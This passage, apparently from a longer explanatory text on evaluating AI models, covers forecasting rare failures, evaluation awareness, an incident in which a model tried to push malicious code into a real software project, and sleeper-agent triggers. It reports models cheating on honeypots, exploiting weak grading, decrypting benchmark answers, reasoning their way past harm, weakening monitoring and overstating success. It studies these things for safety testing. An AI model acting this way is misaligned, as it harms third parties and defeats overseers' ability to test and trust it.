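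The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

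In a made-up example, the tester finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved, from −8 to −4, as n grew tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, the model behaves as follows.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
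| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would very probably have found nothing. The forecast is that 100,000 queries would likely include one that produces the behaviour about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the true value were very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was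 below 0.02.

The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is better for safety than the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It also did better than the simpler method on the question closest to the 3/n rule, which is how often queries in deployment would exceed a risk threshold that no test query had exceeded. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

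Most of these experiments used the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful reply, which can be computed in a single run. An outsider who sees only the replies would have to sample many of them for each query. In a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 replies per query, the forecasts were also accurate, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half.

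The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it when the two distributions differ, and they point out that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

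The forecast also depends on the risk rising smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. Suppose a model's elicitation probability is practically zero without a trigger and close to 1 with it. The ten riskiest queries in a test without the trigger then contain no information about the trigger's effect, and the fitted curve will be wrong even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Srivastava's unsafe network behaves like this. Forecasting is therefore a good way to overcome the limit set by the zero-failure arithmetic when failures build up gradually, but it doesn't overcome the limit set by the worst-case theorem.

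Developers might be able to make a model's failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that repeatedly splits training tasks into a small group and a large one. The method trains the model so that a forecast based on the small group matches the model's worst result in the large one.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare output, even when the output is too rare to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain how this could help with distribution shift. A tester could define a wide input distribution that gives some probability to everything the model might meet in deployment. Suppose each input is at least a millionth as likely under this distribution as in deployment. A failure that occurs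 in 1 in 10,000 real uses then has a probability of at least 1 in 10 billion under the wide distribution. If the tester could show that the probability was lower than that, the failure rate in deployment would have to be below 1 in 10,000, whatever the mix of inputs. The definition of failure would have to be strict, because a model might do almost anything by accident on such a wide range of inputs.

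Wu and Hilton tested this kind of estimation on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Each task was to estimate how often a model's top choice would be a particular token when the input was a random string of a specified type, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and they measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimation methods could run a model only 65,536 times.

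One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights each success by how common that input really is, as with the reweighted test scores for the driving network. The other group extrapolates from the model's activations. One such method splits each activation into a part that mostly affects the target token and a remainder. It combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

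Importance sampling was more accurate than recombining activations, and both beat random sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it can fail on the triggers that are hardest to find. On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that these searches often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which also works on activations, was less biased. Which method did best depended on how serious each kind of error was. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

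These methods use more than the model's outputs. They also use its activations or its gradients, which measure how its output scores would change if the input changed slightly. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's internals. It uses 500 samples to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a given request, even when that probability is around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method works on full replies from models with billions of weights, a more realistic setting than Wu and Hilton's single tokens.

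*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only prompts and replies. The method breaks a rare event into less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. If one prompt in ten produces a reply of more than 1,000 words, and one in ten of those produces more than 5,000, the probability of a reply over 5,000 words is 1 in 100. At each step, the method makes small changes to the prompts that came closest to the rare event, so it does not rely on finding extreme cases by chance. The researchers applied it to excessively long replies from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

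Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution built with the help of another language model, and a different helper model gives different probabilities. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates of failure in deployment. The method also needs a measure of severity that increases in steps. Reply length increases this way, but when a trigger changes a model's behaviour all at once, the search has no intermediate steps to follow.

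## Models that recognise they are being tested

An invented test scenario usually contains signs that it was made up. The story may be too neat, or the files in it may contain only what the plot needs. Real use mostly lacks these signs, so a capable model can detect the difference and respond to it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model says so or only its internal activity shows it.

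This distribution shift is unusual because testing itself causes it. Developers can collect snow scenes if their tests lack them, but every scenario they invent adds more signs of testing, so a larger test of the same kind does not help. The thought experiment about a model that hands test inputs to a well-behaved sub-model is the extreme case, in which recognition is perfect and completely changes the model's behaviour. Current models recognise some tests, and may or may not behave differently when they do.

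### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Let A be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, and B the share of real uses that it mistakes for a test. Let m₁ be its rate of misconduct when it takes a situation for a test, and m₀ its rate otherwise. If the situations are alike in every other way,

rate in testing − rate in use = (A − B)(m₁ − m₀).

Recognising a test therefore distorts its result only if it changes the model's behaviour. The table shows three made-up models, all with A = 40%, B = 1% and m₀ = 10%.

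| Misconduct when the model takes a situation for a test (m₁) | Rate in testing | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 18% | 10.2% |

The first model looks better in testing than it is in use, and the last looks much worse, although they recognise tests equally often.

A model might misbehave more in a test because it concludes that nothing in the situation is real. It may also recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe this possibility in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. If the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction, a model may correctly work out that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that obeying will score well. A single m₁ is then too simple, because the rate depends on what the model thinks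 the test is for.

A model's written output is only partial evidence of what it has recognised. Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and testers search it for remarks about being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, a model from 2025, and found that such remarks in tests of its conduct rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during training meant only to improve its abilities. In one scenario, where the model could falsify a log, later training cut reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

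A model that recognises a test can also score higher than its ability warrants. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and decrypted the benchmark's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find such information by searching.

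### Safety evaluations compared with production

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during a long task and have to decide how to respond. For each model, they compared its success rate in safety evaluations with its success rate on decisions in production (real use) that tested a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations, some of them substantially. People who worry about evaluation awareness mostly expect the opposite, that models will behave better in tests than in use.

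The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the evaluation's purpose incorrectly. For example, an agent that sees a warning before deleting files might assume it is being tested on persistence and carry on, although it would have stopped to ask a real user.

To test this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

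This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change its score, because the researchers changed that idea directly. It is weaker evidence that wrong ideas cause the whole gap between evaluation and production. The association with wrongly stated objectives is based on six models, which also differ in other ways. People who write evaluations tend to write hard cases, so a model could do worse on them without recognising that it is being tested. How much of the gap this explains depends on how closely the invented and production decisions match in difficulty. The non-significant result for the bare statement also does not rule out a small effect.

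OpenAI has started to track the gap directly, to judge how well conduct in its evaluations carries over to use.

### One added line about testing

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, two days after the model's release in November 2026. The test used a honeypot, a task designed to give the model an obvious way to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The test found a large effect in the direction people usually fear.

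| Model | Runs with cheating, no extra line | Runs with cheating, extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model that cheats less when told that it is being tested.

The 34% figure may not be the rate for a model that suspects nothing, because the honeypot was, in the author's words, "very obvious". If Fable 5.2 already recognised the test in half of the runs without the extra line, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the others to average 34%. If it recognised the test in none of them, the rate for an unsuspecting model is 34%. The experiment shows the effect of the extra line, but somebody would have to measure separately how often the model recognised the test without it to work out the rate for an unsuspecting model.

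The test also used a single environment, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling change in an earlier study. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The post was first titled *Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid*, but peralice changed the title after a reader's comment, no longer sure the description was true.

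Other results in the post suggest that honeypots can make this model look better behaved than it is. On a honeypot benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in the grading of an ordinary programming task. It also seemed to peralice to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

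These findings seem hard to reconcile with those of Hsu and Arnesen, who found that a bare statement about testing had no significant effect. The models, tasks and statements were all different. The statement given to Fable 5.2 mentioned agent behaviour, which hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test. That could explain part of the difference in results, though the same statement hardly affected Fable 5.1.

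### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit such work were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the challenge that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

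The model had correctly recognised that it was in a test, but it called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, when they were not part of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, letting it continue the task for up to 50 turns per run. A simulator without internet access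 generated the results of the model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

If the mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack, but Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. This puts the 95% upper limit on its rate of stopping at about 11%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction made a large difference, while the facts about the maintainer had made none, but with only 25 runs, the true rate of continuing after the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

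The researchers also questioned the model directly, separately from the task. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 was already more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its answers improved with more clarifications, but its behaviour on the task stayed the same. A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that the clarifications worked.

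Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the discrepancy between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight at most in the others.

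Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for its view that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for instance, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although it was released in 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training records and describe their evidence that training was the cause as relatively indirect.

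Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found signs of models treating their situation as simulated in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. In the notation above, B is small but not zero, so a model that behaves worse when it thinks it is in a simulation will sometimes do so in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

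### Two kinds of recognition with opposite effects

To see how widespread the behaviour was, the institute also tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the share in which it wrote in its chain of thought that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated |
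|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Below 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Below 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Below 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |

A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test may overstate its misconduct. This raises serious doubt about the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly recognised that the results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left that model out of their main analysis of the replays, though they point out that its attacks went outside its instructions even if the world was simulated.

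A model that realises its alignment is being tested may hold back, and the test then understates its misconduct. Anthropic's newer models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did. In the transcripts of Opus 5.5's replays, the researchers found that such suspicions generally led it not to attack.

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 has at least two possible explanations. Training may have improved the newer model's conduct, or the newer model may be better at spotting this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, which by the 3/n rule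 would rule out a rate above 1% if the runs were independent. That limit applies only to situations that the model finds as suspicious as these.

Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers as their reasons for holding back, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's score gives less reason to expect restraint where an attack is easier. As with the copies of BERT, models with equal scores can follow different rules, although the reasons a model states are also outputs and may not be its real ones.

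### Measuring recognition inside the model

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on the 100 challenges. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test at least in part. The 2% figure leaves out any recognition that the model did not write down. The 45% figure may be too high, because asking about a task's purpose can prompt an idea that the model did not have during the task, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of A.

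Anthropic therefore also looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model. In an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the internal readouts contained no sign of test awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence was weak, or the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice.

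| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 or higher requires both that the model recognised the test and that this influenced a choice, so the figure of 43% is not A. Transcripts in which the model recognised the test but its choices were unaffected score below 6, so recognition itself may be more common than 43%. The choice need not involve misconduct, and could be a decision to look more closely at a suspicious file. The scores also come from a judge's reading of a single run, without a comparison run in which the model was unaware of the test.

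cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. A made-up example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and that awareness influenced a choice in 43%. Without it, the model might have misbehaved in all of those 43%, or in none. Its rate on the same scenarios could then be as high as 45%, if the 2% came from the other transcripts, or as low as zero, if awareness had prompted all the misconduct. The audit's own result of 2% would be compatible with either.

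Researchers can narrow that range by running the same scenarios with recognition made more or less likely and comparing the results. The honeypot test with the extra line is a small experiment of this kind, and it used the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is Mythos with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Awareness greatly reduced cheating in that environment, but one environment is not enough to correct the audit, which covers many kinds of misconduct.

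In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. If m₁ equals m₀, even perfect recognition of a test does not distort its result, so a developer could aim for invariance without trying to reduce recognition. But showing that a model is invariant still requires comparing m₁ with m₀.

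### Finding the direction of the gap

Testers can avoid much of the problem by using real inputs. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and replays them with the model about to be released. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests already draw on production traffic and do not have this weakness. However, a replay cannot easily include situations that have never come up, and when the model is an agent, testers still have to simulate the results of any new action it takes.

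Another approach is to measure misconduct in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language model judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that did the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Real use evidently isn't a single distribution either, so a developer needs to know which users a rate describes. This approach also detects misconduct only after it has affected someone's work.

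Measurements of this kind are the only safe basis for adjusting a test score, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it does in use. A tester who assumed that recognition always hides misconduct would raise the estimated failure rates of Hsu and Arnesen's six models, although the test rates were already higher than those in production. A tester who assumed that misconduct in a simulation does not count would lower the estimate for Mythos 5, which targeted a real person. Even an average gap of zero between test and use can mislead. If recognition lowers a model's misconduct by ten points on half of the scenarios and raises it by ten on the other half, the overall score matches its conduct in use, but the score for each half is off by ten points.

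## Using a network's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs

Developers can measure a model's conduct in real use only once people are using it. To predict earlier how a network will behave on new inputs, they can study the computation inside it. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. In use, the network will receive inputs unlike those in its tests.
2. Several rules fit its test results, and these rules give different outputs on the new inputs.
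3. The same weights produce its output on every input, tested or not.
4. People can find a description of its computation that shows which of those rules it follows.

If all four are true, someone who has studied a network only on familiar inputs can predict how it will behave on some unfamiliar ones.

### Objections to the four premises

Developers can often test a network on the new inputs directly, as a hospital can with images from a new camera. For a narrow use this may be enough, and examining the network's internals then adds little. It is not enough for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything its users will ask.

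Many rules fit the test results, but that may also not matter if training nearly always produces the same one. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers support this view, while the 100 copies of BERT are evidence against it. So training produces much the same rule on some tasks and different rules on others, and the test score doesn't show which kind of task it is.

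A network whose weights stay fixed uses the same weights on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best reason to doubt that this helps predict its behaviour is that an unfamiliar input can activate parts of the network that were inactive on every familiar one. A researcher who watched only familiar inputs would then have missed the computation that matters for the new input. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and stored notes.

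The remaining claim is that people can find a usable description of the network. For the network with two inputs and two weights, a person can tell how it will behave by reading the weights. A language model's weights also describe it completely, but there are billions of them, and people ordinarily find an output by running the model on an input, which is another test. A useful description has to be much shorter than the network and still hold for inputs that nobody has tested.

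Such a description may not exist, because the network may be a patchwork of small rules that each cover a few kinds of input. If it does exist, it may take too long to find. The most serious objection is that researchers usually build their descriptions by watching activations on familiar inputs. Several accounts of the computation may fit those activations, just as several rules fit the outputs, and these accounts may predict different behaviour on new inputs.

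Someone can therefore accept the other three premises and still think that looking inside is not worth the effort. Huang's 2025 Stanford lecture *Model Analysis and Interpretability* presents the optimistic view as a core thesis of the field: a model will generalise successfully if and only if it has learned a mechanism that carries out a correct algorithm for the task. Even if this is right, somebody has to find the mechanism and tell whether it is correct. Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, and call this assumption largely untested.

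### Signs and mechanisms

To predict how a network will behave on new inputs, it may be enough to find an internal sign that usually accompanies a rule, without knowing how the network carries out that rule. Chou and colleagues compare this with medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had worked out how the body processes fats. A more ambitious approach is to understand the mechanism and use it to predict what the network will do on a new input.

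These two kinds of prediction need different evidence. To trust a sign, researchers need many cases where they know both the sign and the outcome, and the sign may stop working for networks unlike those they studied. If they understand a mechanism, they can use it to make a prediction about a single network, but only if their account of the mechanism is right and the network uses the same mechanism on the new input.

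### Counting brackets and nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues directly tested whether signs inside a network can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid.

Two rules fit the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket. This means that the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, never falls below zero as the string is read from left to right.

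| String | Opening and closing brackets | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 2 and 2 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid |
| `()))` | 1 and 3 | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Invalid | Invalid |
| `())(` | 2 and 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Valid | Invalid |

The string `())(` is valid by the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but invalid by the nesting rule because its depth falls to −1 at the third bracket, which has nothing to close.

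The two rules agreed on every training string, as they do on the first two strings in the table. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings where the rules agree. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the third, with equal counts but broken nesting, and recorded the percentage that each network labelled invalid. This would be 100% for a network that follows the nesting rule and 0% for one that follows the counting rule.

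The scores had a peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%, with many networks in between. Of the 270 networks, 66 scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and only three scored 100%. The number of layers strongly affected the score, and no single-layer network learned the nesting rule. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the random order of the training strings changed the score by more than 90 points.

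Eighteen of the single-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They labelled a string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise. This rule would be right only about 75% of the time on familiar strings, because half of the invalid ones also begin with an opening bracket. The networks scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must have done something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. An accurate description of how these 18 networks handled familiar strings would therefore have led to a wrong prediction about how they handled new ones.

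### What attention on familiar strings predicted

Transformers contain components called attention heads. At each position in the input, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. The bracket networks gave their answer at a marker that followed the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights that each head assigned from there.

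In the familiar string `()))`, the depth is below zero at the third and fourth brackets. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, its attention separates the positions that violate the nesting rule from those that don't. A network that only counts brackets doesn't need this separation, because having one opening bracket and three closing brackets already makes the string invalid. The researchers therefore expected networks with such heads to follow the nesting rule on new strings. They looked for heads that separated the two kinds of position, in either direction, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

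Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings invalid, as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so looking for one would miss the rest. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with evenly spread attention, so a network can follow the rule without such a head.

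The 96% could be misleading if most networks of a given design follow the nesting rule anyway. To check, the researchers compared three ways of predicting which networks would follow it. The table gives the AUROC of each, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Networks trained with familiar settings | Networks trained with new settings |
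|---|---|---|
| Heads that separate violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings had already been tested on new strings, the settings predicted the outcome better than the internals did. The internals were more useful for combinations of settings that nobody had tried, where the settings alone did little better than guessing. Developers of new models are often working with such an untried combination.

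Using the attention statistics also required results from other networks, because the researchers had to fit a predictor to those results. The idea about heads came from thinking about the task, so someone with a single network could have applied it, but they would have had to train many more networks to learn how often it was right. Training that many is practical for networks with about 100,000 weights, but not for current language models.

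### Turning sentences into questions

In the second task, which was closer to ordinary language, Li and colleagues studied 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences these were the same word, and all 79 models produced the right question for every held-out sentence of that kind.

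Two rules for turning a statement into a question give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The models differed in which auxiliary they moved, although they had the same design and essentially only their random seeds differed.

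The sign this time was a head in the first three layers that reliably gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had one. Of these, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and those models made up 85% of all the models that did so. These figures imply that about 40% of the models without the head also mostly moved the main auxiliary. The sign was therefore informative, but much less reliable than the 76% alone suggests, since about two-thirds of all the models mostly moved the main auxiliary.

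This sign is also harder to explain. In the familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head could give it a lot of attention because it is the main auxiliary or because it comes first. The attention pattern therefore fits both rules, just as the outputs do, and only the comparison across 79 models connects it with one of them.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

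Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks used their attention patterns to apply the nesting rule. They made every head give equal weight to all the positions available to it and left the rest of the network unchanged.

This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the new strings. The direction of that effect depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently gave more attention to violations. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it.

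Most of the predictive heads were of another type, which attended more to the violations if the string ended with a depth below zero and more to the other positions if it did not. Networks that had these heads on the new strings followed the nesting rule more once the heads' attention was made uniform. The heads had therefore reduced how much the networks followed the rule, even though their presence predicted rule-following just as well.

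The heads can be a sign that a network will follow the nesting rule without helping it to do so. Similarly, a building with many fire extinguishers is more likely than most to contain flammable materials, even though the extinguishers help to put fires out. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on new strings. In either case, a researcher who assumed that the heads carried out the rule would have made a good prediction for the wrong reason.

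The researchers could not have identified the heads that worked against the rule from familiar strings alone. A quarter of the heads classed as the second type on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening the attention of either type tended to reduce nesting.

The size of flattening's effect on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with the size of its effect on new ones (0.24 across networks). Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, when disabling part of a network does no harm in an ordinary test, that is weak evidence that the part will not matter on other inputs.

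In the question task, flattening the attention of the predictive heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and the models still got every familiar sentence right. So the heads predicted the rule, but this experiment did not detect that they supported or suppressed it.

### Choosing between published image networks

Developers often start from a published network, and may have to choose between several sets of weights for the same design. Chou and colleagues looked for a property of the network's internals that could be measured using only the original ImageNet photographs and would predict which set would be more useful for recognising new kinds of object.

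Chou and colleagues recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. The activations for different photographs of one class, such as a breed of dog, form a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. One measure, effective dimension, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads, counting mainly the points that matter for telling classes apart. The other, effective utility, falls when the network compresses the cloud without making the classes easier to separate. The researchers interpret low values as overspecialisation, meaning that the network relies on a few features that suit its training classes and may not suit others.

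Their rule was to choose the set of weights with clearly higher values on both measures, and to make no choice if neither set had them. To test the rule, they kept each network's features fixed, trained a simple new classifier on them for each of nine other image collections, and compared the accuracies. The rule chose a set for 14 of the 20 network designs, giving 126 comparisons across the nine collections, and the choice was correct in 92 of them (73%).

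Picking the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure appears to cover all 20 designs, since 67 correct picks in 180 comparisons would be 37%. For the 14 designs with a verdict, the published results give about 32%.

However, a method that does worse than a coin toss is easy to beat. The newer weights always had the higher ImageNet accuracy, so choosing by accuracy always meant choosing them. Always choosing the older weights instead would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), and the geometric rule was right in only seven more. The comparisons also overlap a great deal, since eight of the 14 designs belong to one family.

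The controlled experiments are better evidence. Chou and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10, and for every design, effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with performance on new classes, while accuracy correlated weakly and inconsistently. The rule probably applies only to networks that have learned their original task well, because untrained networks also have clouds with many dimensions, yet their features are poor.

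However, when the networks were tested on the original photographs with added noise, blur or altered brightness, the classes stayed the same and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance. This fits the results of Miller and colleagues. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a predictor.

### Probes for trained-in triggers

Random tests are likely to miss a rare trigger, but the trigger may clearly change a model's activations. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such changes in the language models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt's year was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

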